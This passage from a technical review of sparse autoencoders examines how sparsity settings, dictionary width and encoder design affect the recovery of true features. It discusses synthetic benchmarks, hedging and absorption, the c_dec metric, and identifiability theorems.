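Here Matryoshka comes last on recovery, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best. They did not test TopK, so their results neither support nor contradict its lead. Part of the conflict may come from the number of latents. With 16,384 orthogonal features, 4,096 latents could not have an average MMCS above 0.5 over the features, even if each latent mixed four of them. TopK's 0.83 suggests that Korznikov and colleagues used a much larger dictionary or averaged over latents instead of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka its special auxiliary loss. The ranking remains uncertain until someone trains all the designs with the same width and settings and scores them with the same measure.

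Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's better recovery an artifact of their simplified data, because on language models TopK did not clearly outperform versions of itself with partly random weights. But TopK also led in their test on SynthSAEBench, which has correlated features, a hierarchy and less noise. So the advantage appears on more than one artificial dataset, even if tests on language models can't detect it.

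### What if real features are not linear?

Every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is a linear direction, yet every autoencoder design they tested makes errors. They conclude that the designs and their training are at fault, and that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. This is their reply to the argument that autoencoders fail on language models because the assumption of linear features is wrong, and that experiments with linear features therefore tell us little. Some variables in real models do not lie along single directions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in GPT-2 small.

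The first part of this reply is convincing, because non-linear features can't cause errors on data that contain none. But they could cause additional errors in real models, and a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that an autoencoder can handle a circular feature.

The second part assumes that the benchmark is easier than a real model in every respect that matters, not just in having linear features, which isn't certain. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar assumption when they say that more realistic data would only be harder than theirs. Their autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B had L0 values from 80 to 320 in 2,304 dimensions. If that many equally strong features were present, the noise from overlaps would be between 0.19 and 0.37, below the 0.45 in their synthetic data. Nobody knows how many features are actually present, so the real noise could be higher or lower.

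Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to choose a realistic degree of superposition. On average, a feature in their benchmark has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, which they estimate is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Total noise also depends on how many features are present at a time, and such a model would need about 100 to match the benchmark.

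Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have better evidence in the patterns that the benchmark shares with tests on language models. In both, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on measures of latent quality but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on those measures, and supervised probes outperform latents. This makes it more plausible that the same causes are at work, although different causes could produce the same ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features real models have or how strongly these are correlated. They hope to add features that spread over curved surfaces instead of single directions, but expect that measuring how well an autoencoder has recovered them will be difficult.

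## How do the sparsity and reconstruction settings change what is recovered?

How strongly a sparse autoencoder enforces sparsity and how many latents it has determine which dictionary has the lowest loss. For many settings, this is not the dictionary of true features, so better training only brings the autoencoder closer to the wrong dictionary.

### The L1 weight and shrinkage

Suppose an embedding contains one feature at strength a, and a latent's decoder column points exactly along that feature with a length of 1. If the latent's activation is z, the squared error is (a − z)² and the L1 penalty is λz, so the loss is

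(a − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = a − λ/2

If a feature's strength a is at or below λ/2, the best activation is zero. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.9, one of strength 0.5 gets 0.4, and one of strength 0.1 gets none. Bal traces this shrinkage to the Lasso, a regression method with the same kind of penalty. Losing weak occurrences matters more for recovery than reducing strong ones, because it lowers the latent's recall, while a latent that is always 0.1 too low still ranks its inputs correctly.

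How far activations fall short depends on the overlap between features. If two features are present together and their directions have a cosine of ρ, the best activations are both too low by λ/(2(1 + ρ)). In the triangle of three features, where ρ is −½, the shortfall is λ, twice as much as for a feature on its own.

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't penalise the strength of activations, so they don't cause this shrinkage. A comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026) is consistent with this. At an L0 of about 380, TopK and BatchTopK explained 97% of the variance and JumpReLU nearly 99%. The L1 design explained 90%, but its L0 was also lower, at 346.

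Lowering λ reduces shrinkage in proportion, but the penalty still influences which dictionary the autoencoder learns. If two dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings equally well, even a tiny λ favours the one with smaller activations. The value of λ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by ten reduces the relative shrinkage from the same λ to a tenth of what it was.

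### What happens when too few latents can be active

Setting L0 directly avoids shrinkage but causes a different problem if it is too low. For example, two features, f₀ and f₁, might be at right angles, each with strength 1 when present, while the autoencoder has two latents but can activate only one per input. We can compare the true dictionary with a mixed one, whose columns are f₀ and (f₀ + f₁)/√2.

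| Features present | Probability | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ only | any | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ only | 0.1 | 0 | ½ |
| both | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If the autoencoder may activate only one latent, the true dictionary has to leave out one feature whenever both are present. The mixed dictionary rebuilds the pair exactly with its second latent, but loses half of f₁ when f₁ occurs alone. The mixed dictionary therefore has the lower error whenever the probability of both features is more than half the probability of f₁ alone. This can happen even when the features are independent, as they are with the probabilities in the table if f₀ is present in two-thirds of all inputs. If the autoencoder may activate two latents, the true dictionary has no error and does better than the mixed one.

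In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how far an autoencoder's L0 can fall below the true L0 before its latents stop matching the features. They simulated five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4, they mixed in a negative amount of it. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

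Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them. This doesn't quite fit the paper's proof that adding a positive amount of a missing feature lowers the error whenever some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder can activate. Taken literally, the proof implies positive mixing for uncorrelated and even negatively correlated features. The mismatch probably arises because the proof covers TopK autoencoders without biases, while the experiments used BatchTopK with biases. BatchTopK drops a feature's weakest occurrences regardless of what else is present, and the decoder bias can make up for the average amount lost. Mixing then lowers the error only when features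 are correlated. If this explanation is right, TopK autoencoders may mix uncorrelated features too, as in the example above, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately.

### Fifty features, three values of L0

A larger simulation in *Sparse but Wrong* had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and an average of 11 present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 50 latents at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the latents matched the features exactly. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were still correct.

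The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73 on 100,000 samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the 50 true directions, limited it to the same L0, and measured an error of 4.88. The wrong dictionary reconstructed the samples much better than the true one at this L0, so the training method had not failed.

In another experiment, L0 changed during training. An autoencoder whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 over the first 25,000 steps ended with the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 ended with many incorrect ones. Both trained for only 5,000 more steps at the correct L0 of 11, so longer training might have corrected some of these features. It is still safer to start with L0 too high, as Claude did on SynthSAEBench, than too low.

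The correct L0 depends on the number of latents. With only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the best results came near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

### Finding L0 from the decoder

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require the true features. If many latents take on a part of the same common feature, their decoder columns become more similar to one another. Their measure, c_dec, is the average similarity over all pairs of latents:

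c_dec = average of |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If the true features are at right angles and two latents each contain the same common feature with weight 0.3 in a decoder column of length 1, the cosine between the columns is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero. In the 50-feature simulation, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there after Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped.

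Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. As a check, they tested probes limited to a few latents on more than 100 classification tasks. c_dec had a clear minimum for Llama, but for layer 5 of Gemma it rose sharply at low L0 and was almost flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the probes did best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point below which c_dec rose steeply. Most of the publicly available autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low.

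At layer 12 of Gemma, JumpReLU autoencoders tolerated a high L0 better than BatchTopK ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, the BatchTopK latents seemed to fall into two groups, some cleaner than at an L0 of 200 and others more mixed. A single L0 may therefore be too high for some latents and too low for others.

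A low c_dec doesn't prove that the latents match the features. Two features at right angles stay at right angles when both are rotated by 45 degrees in their shared plane, so a dictionary of rotated mixtures can have the same c_dec as the correct one. The measure can detect a common feature that has leaked into thousands of latents, which a low L0 produces in the simulations, but it would miss mixing that involves only a few latents at a time. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so if each latent had a cosine of 0.5 with exactly one other, the average would rise by only about 0.000015. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions already average about 0.017.

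### Why different measures favour different L0 values

Other evidence from Gemma 2 2B points to an L0 below 200. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether single latents can detect the first letter of a word. They used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for this model. Average F1 was highest at L0 values of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, because the best value differed between letters.

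F1 counts every false firing in full, however weak, while a probe that combines several latents can give weak or unreliable activations little weight. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a similar disagreement between metrics on SynthSAEBench, where the features are known. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily for four of the five designs, while for the fifth, Matryoshka, it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC rose slightly or levelled off. Restricted probes agreed better with MCC than with F1, so the L0 that scores best on such probes may be too high for anyone who wants each latent to detect its feature accurately.

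The results are compatible if a low L0 mainly damages the latents' directions and a high L0 mainly damages their firing. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction would then require a higher L0 than finding the inputs that contain a concept.

### Schuster's sweep of settings

Schuster tested a much wider range of settings on a very small simulation with three on-off variables, which are on with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. Each variable is multiplied by a shared level drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and the three products determine five observed counts. An ordinary autoencoder with a four-dimensional embedding recovered the products and the counts perfectly, so the sparse autoencoders had all the information they needed.

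Schuster compared three designs. The "vanilla" design is a ReLU with an L1 penalty. The second, which Schuster calls "ReLU", also subtracts a bias from the embedding first. The third is TopK.

| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Number of latents | 8, 20, 40, 80, 200, 400, 800, 4,000 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ |
| L1 weight (vanilla and ReLU) | 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ |
| k (TopK), as a share of all latents | 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 75%, 100% |

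A learning rate of 10⁻⁴ worked best overall. Vanilla autoencoders had the best balance between recovering the variables and avoiding redundant latents. The best of them had an L1 weight of 10⁻³, 20 to 200 latents (5 to 50 times the embedding dimension), and one to five latents per variable. For the ReLU design, the best L1 weight was 10⁻⁴. L1 weights above 10⁻³ produced many more dead latents. If the loss is exactly as Schuster writes it, a weight of 10⁻³ shrinks activations by only 0.0005, so shrinkage probably had little effect on these results.

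TopK did worst. Its reconstruction was less reliable, and the number of latents per variable grew steeply with width regardless of k. Schuster left it out of the later tests on real cells, partly because of these results and partly because a researcher has to estimate the number of active latents beforehand.

The conclusion about TopK depends heavily on how Schuster set k. The shared level is zero in about 14% of samples, so on average only about 1.3 of the three products are above zero. A sensible k would be one, two or three at any width. But Schuster set k as a percentage of all latents, so even the lowest setting activated 20 latents at a width of 400 and 200 at 4,000. Of the 48 combinations of width and k, at most six allowed two active latents or fewer. A k of 100% sets no limit, so nothing pushes the activations to be sparse.

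This can explain the redundancy. If k grows with the width, more latents have to fire for the same few variables, and many of them will be near-copies. Some are probably chance matches, which are common in four dimensions. Schuster also reports that TopK did badly with very few latents, but in that case the percentages make k too small, since 5% of eight latents is less than half a latent.

The sweep therefore shows that a percentage is a poor way to set k, but it is weak evidence against TopK itself. In Korznikov and colleagues' first test, TopK recovered nearly all the features when k matched the average number present. A fairer comparison would repeat the sweep with k fixed at one, two and three for every width.

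The small simulation is also unusual, so its results may not carry over to larger ones. Its embedding has more dimensions than there are products to recover, so it doesn't need superposition. One variable is on 90% of the time, which is far from sparse. Two of the three products have a correlation of about 0.43 because all three share a level.

Schuster nevertheless used the same L1 weight of 10⁻³ for the bone marrow cells, after a small sweep on real embeddings supported it. The resulting autoencoder activates an average of 186 latents per cell for a 20-dimensional embedding. With so many decoder columns available, 20 latents are enough to rebuild any 20-dimensional vector exactly, and the code with the smallest L1 penalty generally needs no more than that. The autoencoder therefore uses about nine times as many latents as it needs, either because the penalty was too weak or because an encoder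 that computes all activations at once can't find the sparsest code.

### Too few latents: hedging

The number of latents can cause mixing even when L0 is right. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an autoencoder with a single latent for two features at right angles. The parent feature was present in 25% of inputs and the child feature in 5%, always together with the parent. The latent should have represented only the parent, but it also contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. The same hedging limited MCC on SynthSAEBench.

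We can check the figure with a short calculation. When the latent fires, the input is the parent alone 80% of the time and both features 20% of the time. The single direction that minimizes the average error is the parent direction plus 0.24 times the child direction, close to the quarter observed in the experiment. Using this direction instead of the parent direction alone reduces the average error per firing from 0.20 to 0.15.

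A higher L1 weight did not stop the latent from including the child feature, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often. A higher weight can help when the child also occurs alone but is more common with the parent. In that case, the latent was a mixture at an L1 weight of 0.001 and correct at 0.1. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second, and a higher weight made no difference. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder bias contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, exactly its frequency. This supports the idea that biases can make up for the average amount of a missing feature.

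To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that had no latent, those parts should move to the new ones. They measured how much the old decoder columns changed along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the change along 64 random directions. The result was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536. L0 had little influence compared with the number of latents. For example, one new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in those links and elsewhere.

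### Many latents: splitting and absorption

Adding latents reduces hedging but makes absorption, the error in the earlier comma example, more likely. Chanin and colleagues used the same frequencies in their earlier absorption study, with a parent feature in 25% of inputs and a child feature in 5%, but gave the autoencoder enough latents for every feature. When the features were independent, it learned all of them. When the child occurred only with the parent, the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child. The decoder column of the child's latent became the sum of both features, so that latent alone could reconstruct both.

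The two studies fit into one table. The errors are averages over all inputs and leave out biases and shrinkage.

| Dictionary | Squared error | L0 | Parent's latent: cosine, recall | Child's latent: cosine, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, correct | 0.050 | 0.25 | 1, 1 | no latent |
| One latent, hedged | 0.038 | 0.25 | 0.97, 1 | no latent |
| Two latents, correct | 0 | 0.30 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
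| Two latents, absorbed | 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0.8 | 0.71, 1 |

With one latent, the wrong dictionary has a lower reconstruction error than the correct one, which leads to hedging. With two latents, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the wrong one has a lower L0, so the sparsity penalty favors it and leads to absorption. Even a tiny penalty is enough to decide between them, so weakening it doesn't reliably prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption at an L1 weight of only 0.00003.

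Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and it was more frequent with more latents and with a lower L0. It is hard to notice in a real model. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, a latent fires on most words that start with S (F1 of 0.81) but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent has about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with the "starts with S" direction but fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

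Splitting is a milder form of the same effect. Chanin and colleagues credit its first description to Bricken and colleagues, who found that a single latent in a small autoencoder can become several more specific ones in a larger one. Suppose the parent feature is "starts with L" and the child is "capital L", which is present in half of those words. The sparsest solution has one latent for small l and another for capital L. Each has a recall of only 0.5 for words that start with L, but together they find every case. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair in Gemma Scope. Splitting does little harm if a researcher notices that the two latents belong together. In absorption, the main latent misses scattered individual words, and nothing about it indicates which ones.

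Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but make hedging worse, because each of their small inner dictionaries is itself a narrow autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave each nested dictionary its own weight in the loss to balance the two errors. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary made the errors almost cancel out. On Gemma 2 2B, making each dictionary's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders. However, a single weight can't balance the errors for every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

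### Choosing settings without the true variables

Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with lower error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for their 50-feature simulation and included an autoencoder built from the true features. At every L0 below 11, the trained autoencoder had lower error, even where its latents barely resembled the true features, so anyone choosing by the plot would have rejected the correct dictionary. They would also prefer the absorbed dictionary in the table above, which has the same error as the correct one at a lower L0.

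The plot can still reveal a bad learning rate or many dead latents, which raise the error without any benefit. Choosing L0 or the width requires other evidence. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK autoencoders. Among the penalty weights that don't worsen reconstruction, it chooses the one with the highest score for monosemantic latents. This is better than looking at reconstruction alone, but the reconstruction requirement could still exclude the correct dictionary, which reconstructs worse than a mixed one when k is too low.

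A design that chooses its own L0 would avoid the problem if its choices were reliable. Top-AFA, for example, adds latents for each input until their combined length is close to the embedding's. In the *ClasSAE* comparison, it settled at an L0 of about 1,184, three times the value chosen for the other designs. JumpReLU was more encouraging in the 50-feature simulation, where a wide range of penalty weights led to an L0 close to the true value of 11. If the same happened in a real model, a range of weights over which L0 barely changes would be a useful clue to the true L0.

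For now, the most defensible approach is to train at several L0 values, starting each run at a high L0, and look for the point below which c_dec rises sharply. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend treating this as one signal among several and checking it against labelled tasks where these exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked very well in simulations but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

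They consider c_dec most useful for models in fields such as biology and chemistry, where there are few labelled tasks to check against. But it may not help much with small embeddings like multiDGD's, because random directions in 20 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.18, and thousands of latents must overlap heavily even if none is a mixture.

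## When does theory guarantee that the true variables can be found?

A guarantee of recovery has to rule out three problems. First, an embedding might have several sparse codes (lists of activations) that reproduce it equally well, even if we know every feature's direction. Second, several dictionaries (sets of feature directions) might explain the whole dataset, even if every code is unique. Third, training might not find the right dictionary, or the encoder might be unable to compute the right codes, even if only one dictionary explains the data. Theorems exist for each problem, under different assumptions.

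### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k active latents, give the same embedding with dictionary D. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. The columns it uses are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of columns for which this can happen, so the codes are unique if

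spark(D) > 2k

The three arrows of the triangle add up to zero, so their spark is 3, and the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active feature. Codes with two active features can be ambiguous because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so the first two features at strength 1 give the same vector as the third at strength −1. If strengths can't be negative, codes with two active features are unique. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary for ReLU latents.

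In d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random directions reach this maximum. Codes with up to 50 active features are therefore unique in Korznikov and colleagues' data, which has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. But finding a code with 20 active features could mean searching through about 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations. A large spark also doesn't guarantee that the code can be recovered from a noisy embedding, because two very different codes may produce nearly the same embedding.

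Mutual coherence, μ, is easier to work with. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, and it puts a lower limit on the spark. Suppose s columns of length 1 add up to zero with weights z₁ to zₛ, and z₁ is the largest in size. Along the first column's direction, the other columns have to cancel z₁, and each can contribute at most μ|z₁|. So (s − 1)μ must be at least 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Codes with k active latents are therefore unique if

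k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, which is not enough to guarantee unique codes. The triangle satisfies it with μ = ½ and k = 2, yet its codes are not unique if strengths can be negative.

When there are more features than dimensions, μ can't be zero. The squared overlaps of n directions add up to at least n(n − d)/d over n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest overlap can't be smaller than the average. This gives the Welch bound:

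μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

The table applies these limits to the two larger simulations. The coherence of the random directions is an estimate. For SynthSAEBench, the coherence is at least about 0.15, the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Features active on average | 20 | 34 |
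| Covered by the largest possible spark | 50 | 384 |
| Smallest possible μ | 0.098 | 0.035 |
| Covered at the smallest possible μ | 5 | 14 |
| μ of the directions used | about 0.5 | at least 0.15 |
| Covered at that μ | 1 | at most 3 |

Both simulations would fall outside the coherence bound even if their directions were ideally arranged. Recovery can still succeed, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. Its guarantee has to hold for the worst combination of features and strengths, which may never occur in the data. In Korznikov and colleagues' first test, TopK learned 99.9% of the directions with an average of 20 features active, four times as many as the bound could cover with ideally arranged directions.

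The restricted isometry property describes a dictionary that roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. For every code z with at most 2k active latents, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If δ is below 1, two different codes with k active latents can't give the same embedding. If δ is small, very different codes give clearly different embeddings, so a little noise has little effect on recovering the code.

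Random directions have this property with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k ln(n/k). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million features with 100 active. With the constant set to 1, recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout would need about 20,000. The same formula gives 101 dimensions for Korznikov and colleagues' data, which have 100 dimensions, and 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. Korznikov and colleagues' data therefore meet the condition only if the constant is no more than about 1, while SynthSAEBench meets it for constants up to 3.6.

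### When is the dictionary itself unique?

If the dictionary is unknown, there are many more ways to explain the data. For any invertible matrix M, the embedding Dz equals (DM)(M⁻¹z), so the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹z fits the data equally well. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹z usually has many more non-zero entries than z.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that the dictionary is unique if the data are sparse and diverse enough. Diversity is essential because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This is true even if their directions are at right angles, so a large spark alone can't guarantee a unique dictionary.

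Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim exact recovery under the spark condition for their ordered sparse autoencoder. It extends the nesting of Matryoshka autoencoders to every latent, so the first latent has to reconstruct the embedding by itself, then the first two together, and so on. According to their theorem, the loss is lowest for the true dictionary, with its features in order of frequency.

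A small example contradicts this. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.9 and never occur together. One is present in 60% of inputs and the other in 40%, always at strength 1. With the true dictionary, the first latent alone leaves an average error of 0.4 and both latents leave none, so the average over the two nested dictionaries is 0.2. If the first latent instead points halfway between the features and represents both, the error is 0.05 for both dictionaries. The nested loss is therefore lower for the mixture, which is another case of hedging.

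The design still did better than the alternatives in Wang and colleagues' simulation of 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. After one-to-one matching, its latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the true features, compared with 0.48 for plain TopK.

Other results give conditions only for a dictionary to be a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the loss. Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass derived such conditions in 2010 for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. The conditions depend only on the data and the dictionary, and don't assume how the data arose. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes their version as covering dictionaries with as many columns as dimensions, and adapts it to wider ones. A local optimum need not be unique, and a very different dictionary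 could have a lower loss.

### A stable dictionary does not fix the codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability without referring to the true features. An autoencoder is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. If the runs disagree, at least one hasn't found the true features, but they could also agree on the same wrong ones.

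A stable dictionary provably isn't enough to guarantee that the true variables can be found. For some dictionaries, any encoder that activates every latent on some inputs has an alternative that reconstructs just as well but activates different latents. For example, if D₁ + D₂ = D₃ + D₄, two encoders with the same dictionary could represent this embedding differently, one with the first two latents and the other with the last two.

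The restricted isometry property would prevent this, but checking it for every combination of latents is impossible in practice. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data, where each combination is the set of latents active on at least one of two inputs. They prove in their second theorem that two autoencoders have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both meet this approximate condition and reconstruct almost every input well. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

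The theorem also assumes that latents occur in varied enough combinations and strengths. For each latent, some pairs of inputs must share that latent and no other. A child feature that never occurs without its parent violates this assumption, because any two inputs that share the child also share the parent.

In a simulation, the true dictionary and its codes can replace one of the two autoencoders. If they and the remaining autoencoder both satisfy the conditions, that autoencoder must match them. For a real model, nobody can check whether the true features satisfy the conditions.

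### Can the encoder compute the right codes?

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied whether a one-pass encoder can produce codes that are known to be unique. Their theorem assumes more features than dimensions, directions with the restricted isometry property, and at least two features that can be active together. Under these assumptions, an encoder made of one matrix and a simple non-linear step always has an amortisation gap, meaning that its codes are worse than the best ones a separate search for each input could find.

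The triangle shows why. Let a(x) be the first latent's pre-activation, with no bias. It must be 1 for both w₁ and w₁ + w₂, so a(w₂) must be 0, and likewise a(w₃). Adding the three gives a(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 1. But the three arrows sum to the zero vector, for which the pre-activation is 0. A bias can't resolve the contradiction, because the latent must also give the right activation when the first feature is present alone at other strengths.

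The theorem shows only that the encoder can't be right for every allowed code. The gap could be tiny on typical data. This is why, as O'Neill and colleagues note, their result is compatible with earlier guarantees for particular kinds of data.

Their main simulations had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared the usual encoder with a multi-layer network and with methods that search for each input's code separately. The more elaborate methods inferred the codes substantially better with little extra computation. However, according to *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), which sparse coding methods can handle dictionaries with tens of millions of latents is an open question.

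The identifiable sparse autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues addresses both the codes and the dictionary. It modifies TopK by allowing negative activations, keeping the k largest in absolute value, and by adding a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition. The fullest version also replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps modelled on a sparse coding algorithm.

They tested the changes on 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. The table compares pairs of training runs. The last two columns give the share of latents active in either run that were active in both, first with the autoencoder's own encoder and then with orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionary.

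| Design | Average cosine of matched columns | Shared latents, own encoder | Shared latents, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| with negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| with the isometry penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| with the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Negative activations account for most of the improvement in the dictionary, but the simulation is well suited to them because its features take both positive and negative values. An ordinary TopK autoencoder needs two latents for each of these features and has only enough latents for half of the features. The gain would probably be smaller for features that are never negative.

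The isometry penalty made almost no difference here, probably because random directions already satisfy the condition fairly well. The penalty's measure sums each latent's squared cosines with the others in the set, then averages these sums over the set. It comes to about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. All four designs scored between 0.098 and 0.106, including the TopK autoencoders, whose dictionaries hardly agreed, so a good score doesn't show that the dictionary is right. The penalty did help somewhat when the true directions formed clusters.

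### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary. They trained autoencoders on some combinations of features and tested them on new ones. With the true dictionary, a separate search for each input recovered the codes almost perfectly, so the embeddings contained enough information. With the trained autoencoder's dictionary, the same search recovered the codes less accurately, because many of the dictionary's columns pointed in substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning found better directions in small problems but also failed in large ones.

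The table above suggests that either the encoder or the dictionary can be the obstacle. For the TopK dictionary, replacing the encoder after training hardly helped. With a good dictionary, the same replacement raised the share of common latents from 0.49 to 0.91.

Replacing the encoder after training also can't rule out that the original encoder caused the bad dictionary. The decoder learns from the encoder's codes, so wrong codes can give its columns the wrong directions. In the simulation, training with the five-step encoder improved both the dictionaries and the codes. This did not carry over to a small language model, where the five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions but separate runs agreed less with each other.

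### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an autoencoder without biases or a sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share their weights, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the features are independent and equally common, and that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. As the probability that a feature is present approaches zero, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. They state that this solution is unique if there are exactly as many latents as features. In the limit, almost every non-empty input contains a single feature, so no other feature interferes with it.

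The condition on the directions is restrictive because, in d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive cosines with one another. Cui and colleagues' own simulation has 200 features in 20 dimensions, so the condition can hold only if the network that produced the embeddings kept at most 40 of them.

The uniqueness claim also fails in a case the theorem allows, where four features lie in a plane as two opposite pairs at right angles. If we rotate all four latents by 45 degrees, they still reconstruct every embedding exactly, and there is no sparsity penalty to favour the correct directions.

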